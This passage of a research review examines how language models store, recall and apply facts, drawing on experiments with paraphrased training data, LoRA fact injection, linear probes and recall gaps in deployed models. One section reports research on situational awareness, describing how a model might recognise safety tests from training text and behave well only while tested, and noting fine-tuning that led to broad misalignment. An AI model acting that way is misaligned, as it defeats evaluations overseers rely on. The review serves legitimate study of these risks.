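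EntiGraph may help with that second problem for a different reason. Its texts would put Finch's name near each fact in new contexts, much as repeating the name and shuffling the sentences do. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, because generating more text increased the number of exposures, wordings and contexts together.

Rewriting documents as questions and answers made a large difference in a smaller test. GPT-4 did the rewriting, and 28 million tokens were enough to reach an accuracy similar to EntiGraph's. Some of the generated questions may have resembled the test questions, which were about the same documents. Generating them also cost over $5,000, because GPT-4 had to read long documents to produce short questions.

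### More questions per fact or more facts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of wordings and request forms on real text in *AFCS*. They use a language model to extract individual facts from Wikipedia, check each one against its source, and write text that must contain it. They extracted 313 million facts from 6.7 million articles and used them to produce summaries, rewrites, continuations and questions.

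They then trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on 20 billion tokens of each kind of data. The table gives accuracy on PopQA and SimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions asked without answer options.

| Training data | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.1 | 3.6 |
| One question per fact | 25.7 | 4.9 |
| Several questions per fact | 27.0 | 5.3 |
| More questions about half of the facts | 24.8 | 4.8 |
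| Several formats | 29.8 | 5.6 |
| EntiGraph, adapted | 23.5 | 3.9 |

Because the token budget was fixed, training with one question per fact meant repeating the same questions more often. Replacing some of that repetition with new questions, so that each fact had several, gained 1.3 points on PopQA. "Several" probably means a small number here, since the filtering rules keep at most two questions per fact. Spreading the token budget over multiple formats gained another 2.8 points.

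The gain from mixing formats is evidence about extractability. Some training questions may closely match the test questions, which would let a model answer from memory of the question alone. The mixture uses only part of its budget for questions, yet gives better results than questions alone, so the model must benefit from the other formats.

Covering half of the facts with more questions about each shows how much extra wordings help. If gains depended only on the number of facts covered, halving the facts would halve the gain. On PopQA, the gain fell from 4.0 points to 1.8, which is close to half. On SimpleQA, it fell from 1.7 to 1.1, so the extra questions may have helped there. On both tests, covering more facts was a better use of the budget.

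Rewriting whole passages can also leave some facts with no exposures, because the language model doing the rewriting omits them. Wang and colleagues found that rewrites from two established methods contained 73% and 77% of the facts sampled from the source articles, compared with 85% for their own method. The omissions were often minor people and places, entries in lists and tables, and exact dates. Ten rewrites of an article may therefore describe its main subject in ten new ways but never mention a date from one of its tables.

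EntiGraph's poor result here is consistent with its success with the 265 documents. According to *It's All Training* (2026), English Wikipedia has about 9 billion tokens in this collection, so a budget of 20 billion tokens allows only about two generated tokens for each original one, compared with 350 in the earlier experiment. EntiGraph's texts about relationships may also suit questions about a story better than questions about one person's occupation.

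Accuracy gains depended on how well known the subject was. For PopQA subjects whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 100 views a month, accuracy rose from 25.1% to 38.2%. For those with more than 10,000 views, it fell slightly, from 50.6% to 49.9%. A likely reason is that the web already describes famous subjects in many ways, so more variation added little.

### Why there is no common number

The experiments changed different quantities, as the table shows.

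| Comparison | Exposures | Wordings | Contexts | Request forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, paraphrases | 10 in both conditions | 1 or 10 | Mostly unchanged | Statements only |
| Lee and colleagues, paraphrases | About equal | 1 or 10 | Mostly unchanged | Statements only |
| Lee and colleagues, auxiliary views | Not matched | Varied | Varied | Questions in some texts |
| Yang and colleagues, EntiGraph | Grew with the text | Varied | Varied | Mostly statements |
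| Wang and colleagues, questions per fact | About equal | One or several | Slightly varied | Questions only |
| Wang and colleagues, formats | Not matched | Varied | Varied | Varied |

Paraphrasing helped least in the comparisons that changed only the wording. Gains were larger when the contexts or request forms changed too. This agrees with the biography experiments, where rewording helped far more when combined with shuffling. But the studies that changed several factors at once can't show which of them produced the gain.

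How much repetition hurts also depends on the rest of the training. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) measured this for ordinary web text with models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. By the eighth pass, the value of repeated text had fallen to about 65% of that of fresh text when the model trained on 300 tokens per parameter, and to zero or below when it trained on five. These figures measure how well the models predicted text in general, not how well they retrieved facts.

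Developers still have to choose how many variations of each text to train on. *It's All Training* notes that many recent models, including those from the Kimi, MiniMax and NVIDIA teams, rely on some form of rewritten text. Its own dataset has 100 different queries with answers for each selected Wikipedia passage, and a later adaptation to telecommunications uses ten versions of each paragraph. *It's All Training* doesn't compare either number with alternatives on the same material.

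A study of how much variation is enough outside the biography setting would need to give a pretrained model the same number of exposures to every fact, divided among one, two, five, ten or fifty wordings, and leave some facts out of all the training questions. Repeating the study with the surrounding facts held fixed and then varied would show whether new wordings help by themselves. The amount of variation needed would probably still differ between an obscure person and a film star, and between a model trained from scratch and one already trained on much of the web.

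## Retrieving a fact and using it

A model that can answer a direct question about a fact may still be unable to use that fact for anything else. Asking when Odette Marlow Finch was born tests only retrieval, while other requests require the model to retrieve the fact and then take a further step.

| Task | Example | Further step |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | When was Finch born? | None |
| Classify | Was Finch born in an even-numbered month? | Decide whether May is odd or even |
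| Compare | Was Finch born in a later month of the year than her colleague? | Retrieve the colleague's month and compare |
| Combine | Who founded the company that employs Finch? | Recall who founded FedEx |
| Act | Write Finch's reply to a letter, given training text that says she always replies in German | Write in German |

### Classifying and comparing

The part of *Physics of Language Models* on knowledge manipulation (2023) covers the second and third tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li started with a model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. When asked, this model could give nearly every birth date and 98% of majors. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on questions that required a step beyond recalling a fact, then tested it on questions about 50,000 other people.

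Some questions were about birth months. Others were about majors, and for these the researchers gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. In one version of the training, the model always answered immediately. In another, half of the examples included the fact, such as "May", before the answer. The table shows accuracy by the number of people in the fine-tuning data.

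| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer, 10,000 people | Immediate answer, 50,000 people | Fact written first, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Is one person's birth month later than another's? | 54.2 | 65.4 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| What is the major's score? | 1.0 | 30.1 | 91.7 | 99.0 |
| What remains when the score is divided by 5? | 20.0 | 23.6 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
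| Is one person's major luckier than another's? | 50.5 | 52.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |

The model eventually learns to sort months into odd and even, but very inefficiently. After 10,000 examples, about 830 for each of the twelve months, it still gets a quarter of the answers wrong. It does hardly better than guessing when comparing majors. A larger model, trained on constantly reworded biographies of 5 million people, still couldn't compare majors after more than 2.5 million practice examples.

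The rules themselves are easy to learn. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it then answered correctly whenever the month was right and guessed otherwise, it would score 91.0 + 9.0 × 0.5 = 95.5%. Its actual score was 94.2%, so most of its errors came from writing the wrong month.

Writing the fact out helps in the same way as reciting a biography before answering. Padding the answer with meaningless words made no noticeable difference. Practice at writing the fact out only slightly improved the accuracy of immediate answers, from 95.3% to 97.5% on even months and from 53.9% to 55.0% on luckier majors. Fine-tuning the model on direct questions first also made little difference.

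One possible reason is that the model retrieves "May" only in its last layers, which leaves few layers to work out that May is an odd-numbered month. The accuracies alone can't confirm this.

A model that can recall a whole fact may still struggle to give part of it. Some models could give a full birth date such as "May 14, 1962" but struggled when asked only for the year, which always came last in the date. Models could almost never identify a person from an attribute unless the training text gave some attributes before the name.

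Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4, which gave the birth dates of individual celebrities correctly 99% of the time. When it had to identify immediately which of two celebrities was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suspect that GPT-4 was trained on fewer examples from the shorter period. Another explanation is that birth dates within that period are closer together, so a rough idea of when someone lived helps less.

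### Repeated statements and varied examples

How a model learns a fact also affects whether the model can use it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 247 invented facts, each in a separate LoRA correction. Most contradict what the model would expect. For example, one says that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

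In the first condition, the model trained repeatedly on a bare statement of the fact. In the second, it trained on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, question-answer pairs, worked implications and contrasts with what would normally be expected. O'Neill then asked five types of question and compared the scores with those of the original model when it had the fact in its prompt.

| Question type | What it asks about Zorvathine | Repeated statement | Varied examples | Fact in prompt |
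|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is unusual about it | 97 | 88 | 99 |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | 95 | 83 | 93 |
| Application | How to turn a solid sample into liquid | 52 | 73 | 91 |
| Composition | Whether a container made of it could hold liquid nitrogen | 40 | 60 | 83 |
| Counterfactual | Whether cooling makes it melt or freeze | 23 | 45–50 | 75 |

Training with repetition made the model slightly better at recalling facts than training on varied examples, but much worse at using them. The figures for repetition come from 24 training steps and those for varied examples from 96, but more repetition didn't help. Accuracy on counterfactual questions stayed between 21% and 23% even after 192 steps.

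Much of the difference depends on how answers are graded. When asked how to liquefy Zorvathine, a model trained on the bare statement often just repeats it. When both conditions had 96 steps, varied examples scored 10.1 points higher than repetition under grading that required the conclusion, but repetition scored 13.6 points higher under grading that also accepted a statement from which the conclusion follows. In many of its failures, the model trained on repetition had therefore retrieved the right fact but not stated the conclusion.

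Models can mostly close this gap without practice at drawing conclusions. In a smaller experiment with 32 facts, O'Neill trained with 24 varied recall and paraphrase prompts that contained no conclusions, and the difference between the two ways of grading fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. Training only on examples that applied the facts gave an accuracy 8.7 points lower than training with these prompts.

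This result can be reconciled with those for birth months, where thoroughly varied biographies didn't enable immediate classification. The Qwen model answered in free text, so even with its separate reasoning mode off, it could state the fact before drawing a conclusion, which is what helped the biography model. It had also learned a great deal of language and reasoning in pretraining.

### Combining two facts

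Writing a fact out first only helps if the model can produce it. O'Neill found that the model often failed to do so when a task needed two new facts. He taught the model fourteen pairs of facts using varied examples and asked 47 questions that each required both facts of a pair. The model answered 32% correctly, compared with 91% for a model with both facts in its prompt.

The model could use most of these facts individually. Yet when asked to state one, it gave the right content only 34% of the time, sometimes mixing up the two facts in a pair. Adding the model's own attempts to the prompt closed only about a sixth of the gap, while supplying the true statements raised accuracy to 63%. A model that had learned only one unrelated fact did about as well with the same help, at 66%, so the rest of the gap seems to come from general damage caused by fine-tuning.

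*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar limit in Llama 3 and GPT-4o. When the models had to answer without writing out the steps, they failed to combine two invented facts but could combine one invented fact with one they had already learned from ordinary text. A question about who founded Finch's employer is the easier kind, because only her job at FedEx is invented.

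Some later models can combine facts they learned in pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

These scores are evidence against the suggestion in *Physics of Language Models* that the weakness may be inherent in generative language models. But facts about Tesla appear in many contexts on the web, so the scores don't show that the newer models could do the same with facts from a few biographies.

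### Learning more facts afterwards

A model can also lose the ability to use a fact when it learns others. O'Neill taught a model twenty facts one after another and then retested the earlier ones. Accuracy was 1% when each fact was taught as a repeated statement and 46% when each came with varied examples.

The model's weights still held much of the information about the forgotten facts. Among facts taught by repetition for which the model now answered every question wrong, the original statement kept a median of 57% of the log-probability it had gained in training, after correcting for general drift. About 70% of the wrong answers to questions about old facts contained material from the newest fact.

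How the model learns later facts seems to matter most for whether it retains earlier ones. In a further experiment, the model retained facts first taught by repetition 47.8% of the time when it learned the next ten from varied examples. It retained facts first taught with varied examples only 7.8% of the time when it learned the next ten from repeated statements. Repeated statements also made the model much worse at using facts in its prompt, so part of this loss is general damage to the model.

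### Active and inert facts

A stored fact can also help a model learn something new. Suppose a model has learned where many people were born, including Finch, who was born in Tucson. It then learns that several other people born in Tucson have a crab as their emblem, while several born in Memphis have a zebra. It is never told that the emblem depends on the birth city. If it can use the birth cities it has stored, it should infer that Finch's emblem is a crab.

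*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) calls a fact active if it supports this kind of generalization, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it in the given task. Mehri and Schütze tested eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, mostly between real things, such as places and their continents.

Researchers replaced the answers for each relation with random animals, so that Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on the animals for some places, presented as emblems in an imaginary novel, until it got all of them right. Then they tested it on other places. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich, since both cities are in Europe.

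To predict which relations would generalize, the researchers measured how easily a linear probe could read the original answers before any fine-tuning:

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and took the hidden state at the last token of "Paris".
2. They reduced this state to 16 numbers, using the directions in which the states for different places varied most.
3. They trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from those numbers.
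4. They tested it on places it hadn't seen, gave each continent equal weight, and subtracted the score for always naming the most common continent.

In the second step, each of the 16 numbers is

*z*ₖ = *v*ₖ · (*h* − *μ*) / *σ*ₖ,

where *h* is the hidden state, *μ* is the average state, *v*ₖ is one of the directions and *σ*ₖ is the spread of the states along it. The division puts all 16 numbers on the same scale. A separate round of testing within the training data chose the layer.

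The table shows how well this measure and ordinary recall predicted generalization across the 70 relations. Each range covers the eleven models.

| Predictor | Correlation with generalization | Correlation after controlling for the other predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87–0.92 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63–0.74 | 0.40–0.58 |

Based on the squared correlations, linear readability accounts for about 76% to 85% of the variation and recall for 40% to 55%. Readability remained a strong predictor, at 0.70 to 0.82, when Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in web text.

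The models' mistakes also fit the explanation. When a model wrongly answered "zebra" for Munich, for example, the researchers translated this back into "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three answers for Munich. The probe's top three included the translated wrong answer in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. For the pretrained model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

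The comparison somewhat favours the probe. Like the name-only probe in the biography experiments, this probe has almost the same task as the fine-tuned model, so their results should be similar. The recall measure uses a single prompt wording for each relation, so it may miss facts the model could give if prompted differently. The correlations also don't show that readability causes generalization.

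Even when a fact is easy to read from a model, the model may not be able to use it for every task. The biography experiment's question about a major's score is almost the same test with numbers instead of animals. The model answered 91.7% of these questions correctly, but it could hardly determine whose major was luckier. The majors were easy to read, since a probe of a model trained on this kind of text recovered all of them before any attribute had appeared.

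A possible explanation is that people with the same score all have the same major, so the model can attach one new label to something it already represents. To compare two people, the model has to retrieve both majors and relate their scores.

### Acting on a description

The last task in the opening table requires the model to apply a fact rather than state it. The prompt asks for Finch's reply to an English letter without mentioning German, so the model must recall that she writes in German and then write the reply in German.

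Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested this in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One, called Pangolin, answers in German, and another gives the international calling code of any country it is asked about. The training text contained no examples of these seven behaving as described. The researchers then gave GPT-3 a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it responded as that chatbot would.

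With 300 identical copies of each description, accuracy was at most 6%. The untrained model scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17% with 300 paraphrases instead of identical copies. Even when only 10% of the descriptions were paraphrases, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one.

Adding examples of three other chatbots following their own descriptions raised the average to 37% with one of the prompts, but results varied widely between tasks. GPT-3 always produced a fixed sentence when the description called for it, gave opposites of adjectives about 70% of the time, and gave calling codes about 60% of the time. With the same prompt, it never answered in German when acting as Pangolin.

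Even the smallest models learned to restate the descriptions when asked in new ways, but larger models were better at acting on them. The task was harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, because the model had to combine two descriptions. The best score on this version was 9%.

#### Why the researchers connect this to situational awareness

Berglund and colleagues were interested in what a model might do with facts about itself. They call a model situationally aware if it knows how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise whether it is being trained, tested or deployed, and knows that these facts apply to it.

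Training data includes papers and online discussions about safety tests. A model taking one of these tests probably won't have the relevant paper in its prompt, so to exploit what it has read, it would have to recognise the test, recall the description and act on it without practice. The researchers call this general ability out-of-context reasoning. A model with harmful aims could use it to behave well during the test and differently after release. The researchers didn't let the models write out any reasoning, because human overseers could read it and notice the problem.

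They also built a small demonstration with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. After training on the chatbot descriptions, the model wrote film reviews as Pangolin, one of these chatbots. It received up to 1 point for a positive tone, plus 10 points for writing in German. The prompt didn't mention German. Models that had trained on Pangolin's description wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, while models trained without that description never discovered the bonus.

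This shows that a fact from training text can steer a model towards a reward it would otherwise miss, but not that the model knew it was in training. Berglund and colleagues say that even perfect scores on their chatbot tests wouldn't demonstrate a dangerous form of situational awareness, and they judged that models at the level of GPT-3 had a weak form at best.

#### What later work found

Later experiments extended the idea beyond explicit descriptions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models inferred an unstated fact from many training examples, none sufficient by itself. In other work, models that had learned to choose risky options described themselves as risky.

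Training on a narrow behaviour can also have broad effects. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers found that a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act more generally as though it lived in that century. Other models became misaligned in many areas after training on insecure code or risky financial advice. These models learned from examples of behaviour, so the results don't show how well a model acts on a plain description of a behaviour.

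*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also used invented chatbots but reversed the task, so that models had to infer a chatbot's identity from its behaviour. GPT-4o showed evidence of this for one of three chatbots, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed none. Recognising a safety test would require a similar inference from clues, which is harder than following the description of a chatbot named in the prompt.

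## Stored but unrecalled facts in deployed models

Large models trained on the web also fail to answer questions about facts that they can reproduce from the original text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, first released in February 2026, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first.

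### Encoded facts and known facts

The researchers call a fact "encoded" if the model can state it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. This is close to storage in the biography experiments. They call a fact "known" if the model can answer questions about it without that text.

One of the passages describes Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The tests of this fact are:

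| Measures | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The passage, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Encoding | The same passage, followed by a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Knowledge | A direct question about who the bassist was, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson |
| Knowledge | A reversed question about which band Paterson formed, in two wordings | Love and Money |

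Each model responded to every prompt eight times and passed a prompt if more than half of the gradable responses were correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either test with the passage, and as known only if the model passes all four questions.

The standards differ because they support different conclusions. If a model reproduces a fact in even one setting, the fact is probably stored in its weights. Failing to complete the passage is weaker evidence that the fact is absent, because a chat model may continue the passage with something else that is true. Under the researchers' definition, knowledge should not depend on how someone asks, so one correct answer is not enough to show that a model knows a fact.

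### Results and model size

The table gives percentages of all the facts. Apart from rounding, the last three columns add up to the share encoded.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
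| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With reasoning, the figures fell to 11% and 12%. These models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling what it stores. In the Gemma family, however, recall also improved a great deal with size. Facts known without reasoning rose from 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. The share of facts that were encoded but not known also rose, from 13.0% to 31.6%, but the larger models had many more encoded facts that they could fail to recall.

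### Whether the passage helps the model guess

The passages average 116 words, and a model might infer the answer from them without having learned it. The researchers tried to exclude such cases. They rejected facts like the country of an airline based in Johannesburg, and only 36% of the remaining candidates passed a later round of checks.

The smallest Gemma model reproduced only 14.3% of the facts, so most passages do not reveal the answer on their own. A stronger model could still make better guesses from the same clues. The study did not test the models on pages written after their training ended, which would have shown how often they can guess correctly.

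Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens. The share was 40% to 50% in all but the three weakest models, and it didn't fall as models got larger. It's hard to tell whether the token helped the models recall a fact they had stored or gave them a clue for guessing the answer.

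Given "Tuc" as the first token of Odette Marlow Finch's birth city, a model could complete "Tucson" without having learned anything about her, because almost no other city fits. Sok and colleagues therefore also compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fitted the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they recognised some answers they had failed to produce.

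### How the scoring affects the gap

Requiring correct answers to reversed questions as well as direct ones raises GPT-5's failure rate on the facts it had encoded from 17% to about 35%. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of these facts, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%.

The 17% figure is more comparable with the biography experiments, which give the model a name and ask for an attribute. In those experiments, even models that answered these questions well could almost never identify a person from an attribute. Failures on reversed questions may therefore have a different cause from the failure with fixed text.

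Calderon and colleagues argue that models do store the link in both directions, because reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in a multiple-choice format. But the options change the task, because a model given Love and Money as an option can check whether Bobby Paterson belongs with that band, which follows the direction of the original text.

Models can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly without having learned the fact. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models on events after their training cutoff, using only questions that the models had never answered correctly in open-ended form. The 32-billion-parameter model still picked the right option about 44% of the time.

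It made no significant difference whether the questions stayed close to Wikipedia's wording or sounded more conversational. This is consistent with the experiment on invented capitals, where the form of the request mattered greatly. Both wordings here are questions, and chat models have been trained extensively on questions.

### Facts about rarely viewed subjects

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the less viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the more viewed pages. The gap between the two groups was thus 5 percentage points for encoding and about 21 for recall.

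Some of that growth comes from the different pass rules. Suppose a model passes any test about a popular subject 95% of the time and any test about an obscure one 90% of the time, with independent results. Its chances of passing at least one of two tests are

1 − 0.05² = 99.75% and 1 − 0.10² = 99%,

while its chances of passing all four questions are

0.95⁴ ≈ 81% and 0.90⁴ ≈ 66%.

The same small difference in difficulty produces almost no gap in encoding but a large gap in knowledge. Results for the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so this effect doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it makes the contrast weaker evidence about recall.

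Popularity also affects storage more than one would guess from the percentages. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode facts from unpopular pages 11 times as often as facts from popular ones. It still encoded nearly all the facts, so most of its failures on unpopular pages were failures of recall.

### Recovering facts by reasoning

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not recall without it, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already encoded. The recovery figures slightly overstate the overall benefit, because reasoning also made models miss some facts they recalled without it.

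Reasoning could also help by making the responses more varied, so that one of them is right by chance. Correct answers should then become less consistent, but they became more consistent in the models trained to reason. They did become less consistent in most of the Gemma models, which had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to.

*Thinking to Recall* identifies two ways in which reasoning helps models recall facts. One is that the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, even if they contain no information. When researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on another, compared with 45.7%. The benefit was limited, and on the first set it declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

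The content of the reasoning helps as well. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement from reasoning. For example, the model at first named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly when given its own list of the first nine. The list seems to work much like a recited biography, by giving the model a context from which it can produce the fact.

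False facts in the reasoning can lead the model to a wrong answer. On the first question set, final answers were correct 41.4% of the time when every checked fact was true, but 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when comparing attempts at the same question.

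Models can learn to use reasoning more effectively to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, studied an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The model answered 45.2% of trivia questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to other trivia questions raised accuracy to 70.0%. It also raised accuracy from 30.7% to 34.9% on a set of Google queries, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, a much harder set.

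Reasoning can also partly make up for a missing name. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether models can retrieve facts about a person or thing without being given its name. Models did very badly when they answered immediately, but step-by-step reasoning let them reconstruct some of the missing links. One would expect this if models store facts under names, although such questions also require the model to work out who or what they are about.

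*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure topics, each with several documented answers. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to 97.3% to 97.8% of the questions, but they often left others out. Reasoning made the answers much more complete for some models but not for others. The models may never have stored the missing answers, so these omissions aren't necessarily failures of recall.

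### Reading facts from hidden states

*Inside-Out* looks for knowledge that models have but don't express, without using the original passage. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing.

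They then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, while another came from a probe of its hidden states. For each method, they calculated

knowledge = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The two correct and four incorrect answers formed eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked only three pairs correctly, because it was very high for "BMW", while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

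The probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These results are useful independent evidence because they can't come from clues in a Wikipedia passage. But the model sees each proposed answer, so the probe measures something closer to recognition than recall. Researchers also dispute what such probes detect. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites research in which hidden states looked the same for some false answers as for correct ones, and predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes of a single model. A probe might therefore rely partly on how hard a question is. Comparing answers to the same question, as *Inside-Out* does, largely removes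 that problem.

### What the training data could explain

The Wikipedia results resemble those for fixed-text biographies, but only the biography experiments can show that the training text caused the failure, because the researchers changed that text and retrained the model. Calderon and colleagues didn't control the training data, and they didn't know how often each fact appeared in it, in how many wordings, or whether it included their questions.

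Page views are only a rough guide to how often and how variedly a fact appears in training text. Popular subjects probably appear more often on the web and in more varied contexts, and developers may add variety by rewriting their training text. The lower recall for unpopular pages could therefore come from too little repetition, too little variety or both.

When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how often a fact appears in it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that this frequency strongly predicted whether OLMo could recall the fact. Ye and colleagues selected people, places and other subjects whose names appeared exactly once in OLMo 2's training data. For rare facts, they report a probe score of 84% and 54% accuracy in the model's answers, with a smaller gap in larger models. The two percentages measure different things,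 so the 30-point difference is not the share of facts that the model stored but couldn't recall.

A subject that appears only once is described in a single wording, like a person in the fixed-text condition, but the biography model was trained on each text about 540 times. Neither study compared facts that appear equally often but in different numbers of wordings, so neither can separate the effects of repetition and variety.
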